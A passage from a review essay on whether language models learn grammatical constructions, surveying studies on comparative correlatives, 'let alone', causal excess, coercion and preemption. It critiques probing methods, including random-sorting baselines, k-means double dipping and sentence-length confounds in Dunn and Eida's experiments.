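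Their figures for RoBERTa-large don't quite fit that summary. After correction with the unrelated adjective, the model scored 70%, 78% and 69% on the first three versions, well above chance on a test of this size. These scores are still modest, though, and a model could reach them by finding the rule that contains "richer" and copying the other adjective. The 2023 journal version, *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, adds to the doubt because it lists DeBERTa-XL at 48% in one table and 67% in another for the same uncorrected items. The lower figure matches the 2022 paper.

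The journal version also adds OPT, a family of models that read from left to right. The researchers compared the probabilities OPT gave to whole sentences, such as "Anna will be sadder than Ben" and "Ben will be sadder than Anna". Most sizes of OPT scored nearly perfectly, but the correct sentence always had the names in the same order as the sentence before it. The researchers therefore rewrote the case with "less" ("Anna is less rich than Ben"), so that the correct conclusion reversed the names. The scores roughly inverted, which showed that OPT had been repeating the order of the names. This is the study's firmest negative result, because it shows what the models did instead of applying the rule.

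### "So big that it fell over"

GPT-4 is far larger than any of these models, so its failure needs another explanation. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (by faulty reasoning, according to the full title), studied three constructions that look alike and differ in what causes what:

| Construction | Example | Causal relation |
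|---|---|---|
| Causal excess | It was so big that it fell over. | The size caused the fall. |
| Affective adjective | I was so happy that I was freed. | Being freed caused the happiness. |
| Epistemic adjective | I was so certain that I saw you. | Neither caused the other. |

The researchers collected 323 sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, and in their main test they delete the word "so". In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness caused the crying, but in "I was happy that I cried", the crying is the reason for the happiness, so the first sentence does not entail the second. With the affective and epistemic constructions, the original sentence does entail the shorter one.

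GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered correctly for fewer than 10% of the causal excess sentences and about 90% of the others. A model that always replied "entailment" would score 0% and 100% respectively, so the high score is not evidence of understanding. BERT had also tended to accept any conclusion built from the words of the premise.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was posed. One prompt put "not" before "so", as in "It was not so big that it fell over", and asked whether the event in the clause had happened. GPT-4 was right on 2% of the causal excess sentences. When it had to choose between "A because B" and "B because A", it was right on 55% of them and on 79% of the affective ones. Neither result shows a firm grasp of the construction.

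Zhou and colleagues also trained probes for meaning on vectors from Llama 2 and from ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The training and test sentences shared no adjectives, and the baseline was a classifier that used only word counts. Probes on the vector for the whole sentence separated causal excess from each of the other constructions slightly better than the baseline did, but probes on the adjective's own vector did not. The vectors therefore seem to contain some information about causation that the models' answers barely reflected, although the small improvement over word counts could have other causes. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues later revisited the three constructions in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) and found strong signals of such distinctions in the probabilities that models assign to words.

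### "Let alone" after 100 million words

Large models are trained on far more text than any person encounters. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) asked what a model learns from an amount closer to human experience. They trained a 97-million-parameter model on about 100 million words, twice from different random starting points, and averaged the results. The phrase "let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times in the training text. It places two things on a scale and puts the second further along it, so "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid" implies that Max is even less likely to eat squid than shrimp.

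The models learned the form of "let alone" well. They scored 88% on the rule that it cannot join two complete clauses, 97% on the rule that it cannot appear in sentences such as "It is the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford", and 99% on the rule that it needs a negative.

To test meaning, the researchers used sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses". The model had to favour the follow-up in which the black pair costs more, and favour it more strongly than after the same sentence with "and" in place of "let alone". An item counted as correct only if the model succeeded with the colours in both orders, so chance was 25%. The models scored 4.9%.

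Models can score this far below chance without having learned the opposite meaning. A model that favours a particular colour word will get an item right in one version and wrong when the colours are swapped, and the whole item then counts as wrong. The researchers found that the models had hardly any preference between the follow-ups. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on a multiple-choice version, so the items are solvable, but the results are only roughly comparable because the format differs.

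A further experiment removed "let alone" and related phrases from the training text, and the scores on form stayed between 92% and 98%. Removing every sentence that contained "let" cut the score on the clause test to 0% and on the sunglasses-type test to 6%. The models evidently learned much of the form from other uses of the words, so even a near-perfect score on form need not reflect a stored pattern.

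### Natural scales and larger models

The colours were also a problem. Nothing about red or black sunglasses suggests which pair costs more, so a model might understand "let alone" and still fail to identify the scale. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test around pairs with an obvious scale, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". A follow-up sentence states that lifting a tiny rock is either easier or harder than lifting a huge one.

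Any sensible model will find "easier" more plausible here, with or without "let alone", so the researchers used the same sentence with "or" as a control. They measured how strongly the model favours the plausible follow-up after a sentence S:

Δ(S) = −log P(implausible | S) + log P(plausible | S).

A model gets an item right if Δ is larger after "let alone" than after "or", which isolates the construction's contribution. Chance accuracy is 50%. The researchers tested 36 models on about 3,500 sentence pairs for each of four phrases: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind".

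With one exception, models below roughly 400 million parameters scored around or below chance, however much text they were trained on. Scores generally rose above that size, and a few models of about 400 million parameters exceeded 90% on both form and meaning, although individual models varied widely. In a statistical analysis that included size, amount of training text and model type, only size had a significant effect. Models trained on human-scale amounts of text all failed on meaning.

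To check that models weren't just relying on knowledge about rocks, the researchers also used implausible sentences, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12b still shifted towards the implied conclusion in many cases, though less reliably than with plausible sentences. Saved copies from its training show that it learned the form much earlier than the meaning. Its gains on meaning correlated with gains in knowledge of physical relations (0.48), but not with gains on form.

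The title's claim is broad for a study of four closely related English phrases. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) is a wider test, with 43,000 items on nine constructions, including the ditransitive, the resultative, "let alone" and the comparative correlative. After "Anna bought Ben a gift", for example, a model should assign a higher probability to "The one who received the gift is Ben" than to the same sentence ending in "Anna". On a sample of 896 items, the majority of three native speakers chose the intended answer 96.65% of the time.

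| Model | Parameters | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on child-scale text | small | near chance |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 57% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 54% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 54% |
| Pythia from about 1.4B upwards | 1.4 to 12 billion | most constructions rise above chance |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | still fails on some constructions |
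| GPT-5 | undisclosed | most constructions correct |

Scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved only in the larger Pythia models. Oba and Sugawara could not read GPT-5's probabilities, so they asked it questions instead, and its result is not strictly comparable with the others. In Llama 3.1, extra training to follow instructions generally helped with clause patterns such as the ditransitive but lowered scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

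They also tracked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 through training. Scores on BLiMP, which tests grammatical form, levelled off after about 50 billion tokens, while scores on constructional meaning kept rising until the end. In between, the models temporarily relied on shortcuts, such as choosing the same person whether the question was about the giver or the receiver.

Two details limit what the good scores show. In the comparative correlative items ("Anna works harder than Ben. The one who becomes stronger is …"), the right answer is always the person named first, so a habit like OPT's would help. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words with invented ones in four clause patterns, Llama 3.1 70B dropped to slightly above chance. Much of its success with real sentences must therefore have come from the content words, a possibility that Li and colleagues' nonsense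 sentences had left open.

### Size or test?

The small models mostly did fail to learn the meaning. Models trained on human-scale amounts of text failed on the colour items, the items with natural scales and CxMP, three tests with different designs. Model size explains part of this, and the amount of training text may too, since the smallest models in these studies often saw the least text. The 2022 results fit the same pattern. RoBERTa-large reached about 70% on the corrected comparative correlative test and 67% on CxMP, so it probably had partial knowledge that the earlier study reported as none.

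The older tests made the failure look more complete than it was. Biases toward certain word orders and word choices hid what RoBERTa-large had learned, and the scoring rule lowered the "let alone" figure to 4.9%. No study has yet run the colour items on the mid-sized models that passed the newer ones, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference in results comes from model size and how much from the test.

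Size cannot explain GPT-4's failure on causal excess, however. The swing in results between prompts suggests that the failure comes from the test, in particular from the models' tendency to answer "entailment". Neither of the 2026 benchmarks includes this construction, so they don't show how later models would do on it.

### Stretching a pattern and avoiding one

Speakers do more with constructions than understand them. They stretch a word's meaning to fit a pattern, which linguists call coercion. In "She drained the bottle", for example, the bottle stands for its contents. Speakers also avoid some wordings that seem possible. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but hardly ever "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. Goldberg and others explain this by statistical preemption, in which a learner who keeps hearing one wording where another would have worked infers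 that the other is not available.

Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested both abilities in models from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4. For coercion, four sentences presented an invented noun as a container ("glempkit") or a substance ("tropmir"). The model then chose the more natural of two endings, in which someone either sips the container or chips the substance. For preemption, the model chose whether to put an adjective before the noun or in a relative clause. Some adjectives were real and some invented, and half of the invented ones began with *a-*, like "asleep". The table shows how often models and people chose the container ending and how often they put each adjective before the noun.

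| | Container ending, invented nouns | "asleep" type | "sleeping" type | Invented, with *a-* | Invented, without *a-* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53% | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| People | 94% | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |

Qwen3-32B scored 85% on coercion, higher than GPT-5.4. The claim that models coerce holds only for these larger models. With 60 items, any score below about 63% could be the result of guessing, and GPT-4o-mini and the small instruction-trained models fall in that range. The test also concerns verbs as much as constructions, since the verb "sip" is what requires a liquid.

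The contrast is sharper for preemption. The models that chose between two written options avoided "the asleep cat", but none of the models extended the restriction to invented adjectives as strongly as people did. GPT-5.4 even placed invented adjectives beginning with *a-* before the noun more often than other invented adjectives. Yet when Bonial and colleagues asked the models directly which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep", the models were right nearly every time. The researchers conclude that models recognise the category but don't apply the restriction that comes with it. However, the models may be recognising the category partly by spelling, because the first letter is enough to sort the words. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which people produced sentences instead of choosing between them, so only the general pattern is comparable.

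The result for the ditransitive was similar but weaker. "I gave him the ball" is normal English, but "Push me the box" sounds odd. GPT-5.4 chose the ditransitive for 37.5% of real transfer verbs and 15% of verbs like "push". With invented verbs whose meaning came from context, the figures were 32.5% and 20%. GPT-4o-mini also kept a clear difference with invented verbs, but in the other models the difference shrank to five percentage points or less.

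Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, argue that models do learn by preemption. They tested 14 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters on real verbs such as "donate", which resists the ditransitive ("She donated the library the books"). In LLaMA-2 7B, the unusual order raised surprisal (how improbable the model finds a text) by 2.41 bits per word for strongly restricted verbs and by 0.33 for verbs that allow both orders. Across 80 verbs, these differences correlated with human judgements at 0.79. The effect was also much larger for verbs with a single established alternative than for equally frequent verbs without one, as preemption predicts. Further training on text with altered frequencies of the competing form shifted the models' preferences in the predicted direction.

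The two studies are compatible on familiar words, because in both the models avoid combinations that English speakers avoid, but they differ on the cause. Bonial and colleagues cite a training experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) on verbs such as "disappear", which take no object in standard English. If models learned to avoid "disappeared it" from examples like "made it disappear", removing those examples from the training text should have made the wrong form more probable, but it became less probable. This suggests that the examples indirectly supported the wrong form.

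## The view that probes would confirm constructions that do not exist

Most tests of constructions in language models start from a construction that linguists already recognise. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida instead collected sentences that linguists regard as examples of a single construction, had a model divide them, and checked whether the usual tests would confirm the division. The tests confirmed it with high scores. Dunn and Eida call such a distinction a false-positive construction, because a test attributes it to the model although linguists do not recognise it. They conclude that probing has a confirmation bias.

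Their argument about method is sound, but their experiments support it less well than the scores suggest. In one experiment, random answers would have scored about as high as GPT-4 did. In the other, the classifier predicted labels that an algorithm had computed from the classifier's own input.

### What a probe cannot refute

Dunn and Eida illustrate the usual procedure with "a terrible five weeks", an unusual variant of "five terrible weeks". A linguist decides from their own judgement of the sentences that this is a construction. If a model cannot tell the two patterns apart, researchers conclude that it has not learned the construction. If it can, they conclude that the construction is learnable from text alone. Both conclusions assume that the construction exists, so no result can count against it. Dunn and Eida mention one exception, a 2020 study by Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues,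 which used constructions identified by an algorithm that could therefore be refuted.

The procedure also misses anything that a model has learned and people have not. Suppose that a speaker of English knows 10,000 constructions and a model has learned 9,000 of them, so its recall is 90%. If the model has also learned 20,000 distinctions that no speaker recognises, its recall is still 90%, but its precision is 9,000 out of 29,000, or 31%. Researchers who test only known constructions would get the same result in both cases. Minimal pairs don't solve this problem, because researchers can write them only for constructions they have already thought of.

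How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Researchers who want to know whether BERT separates ditransitives from caused-motion sentences do not need to prove that the ditransitive exists. But Liu and Wu argued from BERT's groupings that constructions are more than convenient tools for analysis. That inference needs a test that could have produced evidence against constructions. Dunn and Eida advise linguists not to accept probing results as support for a theory yet, and see the problem as part of construction grammar's wider difficulty with falsifiability.

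### Five hundred sentences in five sets

Dunn and Eida took the sentences for their experiments from the English part of Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. They searched the annotations for five clause types, kept 100 sentences of each, and checked by introspection that each set contained only one clause-level construction.

| Clause type | Example |
|---|---|
| Intransitive | One little boy stands up. |
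| Transitive with a noun phrase as object | They just built a hotel in Syria. |
| Transitive with a clause as object | Quinn realized that he should be going. |
| Passive | Tropical cyclones are sustained by a form of energy called latent heat. |
| Double object (ditransitive) | I faxed you the promotional on the Nimitz post office. |

The sentences in a set share a clause pattern and its general meaning but differ in vocabulary, topic, length and internal structure. For example, some double-object sentences have pronouns as objects and others have full noun phrases. The experiments test whether a model treats each set as one construction, as linguists do, or splits it into several.

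### Sorting sentences under invented names

The first experiment used GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a prompt from earlier work by Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi. The original prompt names a construction, gives one example, and lists six sentences. The model has to pick out the three that are instances of the construction.

Dunn and Eida replaced the real names with five invented ones, such as "Pristine Exemplar construction" and "Reverted Focus construction". They also drew the example and all six sentences from the same clause type, so the task had no correct answer, but GPT-4 still had to choose three sentences. They ran 2,500 prompts, 100 for each combination of name and clause type, with a different example sentence in each of the 100.

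They reasoned that if GPT-4 had no underlying distinction to draw on, its choices would vary with the name or example in the prompt. They therefore measured how consistently it grouped the same sentences together. Two sentences count as grouped together if GPT-4 chooses both or rejects both. A pair grouped together four times, with four different examples, has 100% agreement, while a pair grouped together twice and apart once has 66%.

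Consistency ranged from 90.3% to 94.5% across the 25 combinations, and the invented name made little difference. Casting the model as a linguist analysing grammar in the prompt did not significantly change the results. GPT-4 replied only a few times that none of the sentences matched.

Dunn and Eida then looked for larger groups. They recorded how often each sentence appeared with each other sentence in GPT-4's answers, and used the k-means algorithm to divide each clause type into two groups on that basis. Between 71.1% and 80.5% of the sentences appeared only with sentences from their own group. Dunn and Eida found no grammatical difference between the two groups of passives. One group included "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters", and the other included a sentence about pressure for change that also used "is driven by".

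Dunn and Eida infer that GPT-4 "hallucinates" constructions, and that a linguist who had proposed such a distinction would have found it confirmed. They draw a possible reason from one of GPT-4's rare refusals, in which it wrote that no sentence had a possessive pronoun such as "theirs" as the subject of a subordinate clause after a verb like "knew". They find this description partly nonsensical and far too specific. They think people form constructions by forgetting the details of individual sentences, whereas large models retain them. That may be true, but a single refusal is little evidence about how GPT-4 sorted the sentences in the other prompts.

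### What random sorting would score

Dunn and Eida report no score for random answers, but one can be calculated from their design. The six sentences in a prompt form 15 pairs, and the full set of 100 sentences forms 4,950, so a given pair has a 1 in 330 chance of appearing in any one prompt. Over the 100 prompts behind each percentage, about 1,300 different pairs should appear at least once, and 86% of those only once. GPT-4 cannot give conflicting answers about a pair it sees once, so that pair counts as fully consistent whatever the answer.

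Now suppose that someone chooses three of the six sentences at random in every prompt. Each sentence ends up with two of the other five, so any two sentences land together with probability 0.4 and apart with probability 0.6. If a pair appears twice, the two outcomes agree with probability

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

and the pair scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.5. The average for such pairs is 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76.

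| How often a pair appears in 100 prompts | Share of all pairs that appear | Average score if sorting is random |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 85.7% | 1.00 |
| Twice | 12.9% | 0.76 |
| Three times or more | 1.4% | 0.76 |

Random sorting averages 97% overall if every pair counts equally, and 94% if every appearance of a pair counts equally. GPT-4's 25 scores average 93%, so on this calculation the experiment gives no evidence that GPT-4 sorted the sentences by any stable distinction.

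The calculation assumes that each prompt drew its six sentences at random, as Dunn and Eida describe, and that a pair's score is the share of its more frequent outcome. They explain the scoring only through examples, which fit this rule. The score cannot be the share of "together" outcomes, because a split into three and three puts only six of the 15 pairs together, and the result would always be about 40%. They might have left out the pairs that GPT-4 never grouped together. Random sorting would then score 92% if every pair counts equally and 85% if every appearance does, so GPT-4 could have been somewhat more consistent than random sorting.

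Random sorting would also produce no difference between the invented names. Besides, two names can have the same consistency score even if GPT-4 grouped different sentences under each. A stricter experiment would present the same six sentences many times, with different names and examples. Every pair of sentences would then recur, and the score for random sorting would fall towards 60%, making real consistency easier to detect.

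The figures for the larger groups also lack a baseline. If k-means had produced two groups of 50 sentences, about half of all random pairs would fall in the same group, and with groups of 90 and 10, 82% would. K-means also fits its groups to the data, which raises the figure further. Dunn and Eida do not give the group sizes.

The experiment also does not show that any analysis could be confirmed in this way. A linguist who believed in the "Pristine Exemplar construction" would decide in advance which three of the six sentences were instances, and GPT-4 would have to choose the same three. If the linguist's category corresponded to nothing that GPT-4 could detect, the two would agree on an average of 1.5 sentences out of three, and on all three in only one prompt in 20. Dunn and Eida compared GPT-4's answers only with its other answers, so they did not test any linguist's hypothesis.

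### Splitting a clause type in two

The second experiment tested representations and is closer to the probing studies. Dunn and Eida ran the 500 sentences through Pythia-1.4B and mean-pooled the vectors from its last two layers. They first checked that these vectors distinguish the five real clause types. For each pair of types, they trained a logistic regression classifier, the kind of linear probe described earlier, on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the split so that every sentence was tested once.

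They then used k-means to split the 100 sentences of each clause type into two groups. They trained a new classifier to predict which group a sentence belonged to, and tested it in the same way. A high F-score would mean that the probe had confirmed a distinction that linguists do not make.

They ran everything twice, once on the original vectors and once on vectors meant to contain less vocabulary and more grammar. To make the second kind, they shuffled the words of each sentence, computed a vector for the result, and subtracted it:

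g = h(sentence) − h(shuffled sentence).

For instance, "Pat baked Chris a cake" might become "cake Chris a baked Pat". The shuffled version keeps the words but loses most of the information that English expresses through word order. Subtracting its vector should remove what the model gets from the words alone.

| Clause type | Real type against the others, original vectors | Same, after subtraction | Two k-means groups within the type, original vectors | Same, after subtraction |
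|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Transitive (noun phrase) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Transitive (clause) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Passive | 0.91 | 0.85 | none | 0.99 |
| Double object | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The probes recovered the invented groups better than the real clause types. Dunn and Eida conclude that the model draws clear distinctions that do not exist for people, and that the probe would have confirmed these distinctions if a linguist had proposed them.

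Subtraction lowered the scores for every real clause type by 0.05 to 0.09. Dunn and Eida describe this as interesting but don't explain it. One likely reason is that the words themselves indicate much of the grammar, whatever their order. A shuffled passive still contains "by" and a form of "be", and a shuffled sentence with an object clause often still contains "that", so subtraction also removes clues to the clause type. The classifiers may also have relied partly on vocabulary that happened to be more common in one type.

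The scores for the invented groups barely changed, and Dunn and Eida offer the second set of vectors as a check that vocabulary and topic do not explain the groups. However, k-means evidently ran again on the new vectors, since the passives had no usable split in the original vectors but had one in the new vectors, which the probe predicted at 0.99. Sentences grouped together before the subtraction may therefore not be together after it. High scores in both columns show that each set of vectors could be split in a way a probe can predict, but not that the same distinction survived the removal of vocabulary.

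### Why the classifier almost had to succeed

K-means looks for groups by repeating two steps. It assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, until nothing changes. In the end, a vector h belongs to the first group if it is closer to the centre c₁ than to c₂:

|h − c₁|² < |h − c₂|².

Multiplying out the squares and cancelling the term that appears on both sides gives

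2(c₁ − c₂)·h + (|c₂|² − |c₁|²) > 0.

This has the form w·h + b > 0, the same rule a linear probe uses to choose between two labels. K-means with two groups therefore always divides the vectors by a flat boundary, so some linear probe is guaranteed to reproduce the labels perfectly. The only open question is whether 80 sentences are enough to find a boundary close to that one.

Suppose that ten sentences differ along a single line and lie at the points 1, 2, 3 and so on to 10, with no gap to suggest two kinds of sentence. K-means still puts 1 to 5 in one group and 6 to 10 in the other. If a researcher hides sentences 3 and 8 and trains a classifier on the rest, it will place its boundary near 5.5 and label both correctly. Only a hidden sentence right next to the boundary, such as 5, could be mislabelled. With 100 sentences on the line, perhaps one or two would be, for a score of 0.98 or 0.99.

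If the sentences varied equally in all 2,048 numbers of Pythia-1.4B's vectors, a sentence's label would depend mostly on its individual peculiarities, because each vector pulls the centre of its own group towards itself. A probe trained on other sentences would then score close to guessing on hidden ones. High scores therefore need strong variation along a few directions that many sentences share.

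Such variation is common in transformers, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) links it to anisotropy, the crowding of vectors that Li and colleagues corrected for. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that, for DeBERTa on a corpus of comments, the direction of greatest variation accounts for 32% of the total variance and the top ten directions for 66%. In two models built to represent sentences, the figures are 3 to 4% and 21 to 23%.

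Pythia may differ from DeBERTa. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) counts the dimensions whose variance is more than five times the average in models given further training on several tasks. BERT had 62 of these and RoBERTa 64, while Pythia-70M, a much smaller relative of the model that Dunn and Eida used, had only four. But a low count does not rule out a dominant direction. GPT-2 had only eight such dimensions, but the largest had a variance of about 3,500, compared with about 5 for BERT's largest. The most direct evidence that Pythia's vectors vary more in some directions than others is the scores of 0.93 to 0.99, which would otherwise be hard to reach.

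Statisticians call this problem double dipping, which means using the same data to form groups and to test whether the groups differ. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, generated 100 points from a single cloud with no groups and had k-means divide them into three. Ordinary significance tests then showed large differences between the groups far too often. Chen and Witten also tried forming the groups on one part of the data and assigning the remaining points to them for testing, but the labels of those points still depended on their own values, so the test was just as misleading. Dunn and Eida's held-out sentences have the same weakness, and k-means had also used them to form the groups.

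A linguist, by contrast, reads "I faxed you the promotional" and calls it a double-object sentence without looking at any vector, so a flat boundary may not separate it from the passives. Probes for linguists' labels can fail, as those of Zhou and colleagues did when the classifier saw only the adjective's vector. If labels were assigned by tossing a coin, a probe with 2,048 weights could fit them perfectly on 80 training sentences, but it would score about 0.5 on the other 20. The success with k-means labels therefore does not show that a probe would confirm every category a linguist might invent.

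On the original vectors, the invented groups scored higher (0.94 to 0.99) than the real clause types (0.88 to 0.93), but this is uninformative for the same reason. K-means produces groups that are easy to separate with a linear boundary, whereas the clause types are defined by English grammar, independently of Pythia's vectors.

Unequal group sizes could also inflate the scores. Dunn and Eida write that the original vectors for the passives formed a single group, which left nothing to classify. K-means normally returns as many groups as the user requests, so the second group was probably tiny. If other splits were lopsided, a classifier could score well by always predicting the larger group. With 90 sentences in one group and 10 in the other, this strategy has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for the larger group, which gives an F-score of about 0.95. Whether this happened depends on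 the group sizes and on a scoring detail that Dunn and Eida do not report.

### What the invented groups have in common

Dunn and Eida read the groups to see whether Pythia encoded a distinction that linguists had missed. They matched sentences from the two groups by verb. One group contained "In March 1613 he bought a gatehouse in the former Blackfriars priory", and the other contained "He bought a postcard of brilliant blue sea and dazzling white ruins". Both use the verb in the same sense and with the same clause pattern. Dunn and Eida found no grammatical difference within any matched pair, and no other clear confound.

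The printed examples differ in length. The table gives the word count of each of the three sentences printed from each group, including the passives that GPT-4 sorted in the first experiment.

| Sentences | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive with a noun phrase, Pythia-1.4B | 8, 12, 8 (mean 9.3) | 12, 12, 12 (mean 12) |
| Transitive with a clause, Pythia-1.4B | 10, 9, 15 (mean 11.3) | 9, 15, 21 (mean 15) |
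| Passive, GPT-4 | 10, 17, 11 (mean 12.7) | 15, 19, 16 (mean 16.7) |

Three sentences per group are far too few to establish a pattern, and Dunn and Eida selected them for their verbs. They did not control for length, partly because they could not choose which sentences k-means would put in a group. In a footnote, they state that a quantitative analysis ruled out factors like sentence length as the sole explanation, but they give no figures. Length could still plausibly contribute, because averaging makes a sentence's vector depend on its length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives this effect mathematically. Subtracting the shuffled sentence, which has the same number of words, should remove some of length's influence but not necessarily all of it.

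The groups might also reflect constructions other than the clause pattern. In construction grammar, a sentence combines many constructions, and only the clause pattern was constant within each set. "They can cause property damage, create a mess, and produce unpleasant smells" joins three predicates with a conjunction. "Nor did she realize that he wrote popular literature" opens with a negative word that puts *did* before the subject. Linguists recognise both patterns. If Pythia's vectors separated sentences partly by such features, the groups would reflect real grammar, and only the claim that they were different clause types would be false. Dunn and Eida's printed examples don't show such a feature running through a whole group, but they are too few to rule one out.

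Sentences with the same clause pattern have different vectors, because a model also represents what the sentences are about. K-means can split these vectors into two groups whether or not the model treats the groups differently. To call the result a construction that the model has learned, one would need evidence that the model distinguishes the groups, such as a difference in the words it predicts.

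### How to test for false positives

Although the experiments are weak, they point to a test that probing studies lack. Researchers rarely report how well their method would do on a category that does not exist, though other fields have worked out how to measure this.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, re-examined the well-known claim that depression has four biological subtypes, which came from a 2017 study that clustered patients by their brain activity and symptoms. They repeated the analysis with 187 other patients and found that three groups fitted best. They then repeatedly drew 187 random points from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same spread and correlation as their data, and clustered these points in the same way. The random points often formed groups as distinct as those of the patients (p = 0.45 on one measure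 of separation and 0.19 on another), so they had no evidence that the patients formed separate groups.

The same procedure would work for Pythia. Researchers could fit a single normal distribution to the 100 vectors of a clause type, draw 100 artificial vectors from it, split them with k-means and train the classifier on the resulting groups. If the artificial groups also scored between 0.93 and 0.99, Dunn and Eida's scores would be no evidence of extra constructions in the model. If the real sentences scored clearly higher, something would have to explain their groups, but it might still be length or topic.

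Dinga and colleagues also warn that a clustering can be stable when there are no real clusters. This applies to the GPT-4 experiment, in which Dunn and Eida took consistent sorting as the sign of an underlying construction. *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, on clustering in psychology, recommends that researchers always first consider whether all the data belong to one group. The risk of finding false groups is especially high when the measurements correlate, as the numbers in a transformer's vectors often do. Cell biologists face a similar problem when an algorithm splits a single type of cell in two and they then look for genes that differ between the halves. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) and *ClusterDE* both develop corrections for it.

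These corrections deal with groups that come from an algorithm, but most probing studies use a linguist's categories, which need a different check. Linguists could write decoy categories before anyone looks at the vectors. For example, a linguist could divide passives by whether the subject is a person or a thing, on the false hypothesis that these are two clause constructions. A probe would probably score well, because models represent the difference between people and things. Dunn and Eida's warning applies fully here, since the probe would detect a real property of the sentences and a careless researcher could take its score as proof of a construction. If a study reported several decoy scores next to the score for the construction of interest, readers could see how much the construction added.

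A test of meaning offers more protection, because a linguist has to state what the construction means and derive a prediction from it. Scivetti and colleagues checked whether a model favoured the conclusion implied by "let alone" more strongly when given that phrase than when given "or". The "Pristine Exemplar construction" implies nothing, so nobody could write test items for it. Dunn and Eida partly accept this, remarking in a footnote that earlier work that combined identifying constructions with testing inference would have gone wrong only in the identification task.

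They presented the paper in September 2025 at a workshop on construction grammar and language processing in Düsseldorf. Bonial, Weissweiler and Tayyar Madabushi, who helped to edit the workshop's proceedings, had all run experiments of the kind the paper criticises. There appears to be no published reply. In their 2026 overview of work on models and constructions, Guo and colleagues cite the finding that sentences with the same construction lie close together in vector space, but they do not raise the objection. Their own results do not depend on that finding, because they come from the probabilities that models assign to text and not from a probe.

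## Whether sentence length explains the results

Sentences of different constructions often differ in length, so a probe may be able to tell them apart by length alone. Length was a possible cue in the sorting task, in both studies of BERT's layers, and in the groups that Dunn and Eida found within each clause type in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*. It could explain much of the sorting result. Weissweiler and colleagues gave true instances and distractors the same lengths, so length cannot explain the result of their probe for the form of the comparative correlative, which is the best-controlled result in this literature.

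### How length gets into a vector

A model has to track word order, and the position of the last word indicates the sentence's length. BERT encodes position by adding a different vector for each position to the words' starting vectors. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a probe to estimate the number of words in a sentence from BERT's mean-pooled vectors. The rounded estimate was exactly right for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. In the higher layers the probe relied mostly on the full stop and the marker that BERT places at the end of its input. The 44% understates the problem, because a probe for constructions can use length without counting exactly, as long as it can tell four words from seven.

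Leaving out the position vectors would not solve this. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single attention head can recover a word's position without them. The proof uses starting vectors in which one entry is 1 for the marker at the start of the text and 0 for every other word. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the t items so far, this entry averages to 1/t, which identifies the position. The proof does not establish that trained networks do this.

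Mean pooling adds an effect of its own. Suppose that each word's vector deviates from a common average in an unrelated direction, with a mean squared deviation of s². The average of n such vectors then has a mean squared deviation of

s² / n,

which is 0.25s² for four words and 0.14s² for seven. Longer sentences therefore lie closer to the centre of the space, whatever they mean. Anything that occurs once per sentence also counts for less in a longer one. A full stop makes up a fifth of the average in a four-word sentence and an eighth in a seven-word sentence.

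Liu and Wu's *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* adds up the attention that a word receives from the rest of the sentence, and this sum depends on length in a less predictable way. If each of n tokens spread its attention evenly, the sum would be (n − 1)/n, which barely changes with length. If each token instead gave a tenth of its attention to the object, the sum would be (n − 1)/10. Counting the start and end markers as tokens, that is 0.6 for a five-word transitive and 0.9 for an eight-word caused-motion sentence. Dividing by the number of tokens would mostly remove the effect of length in the second case but would introduce one in the first, so there is no simple correction.

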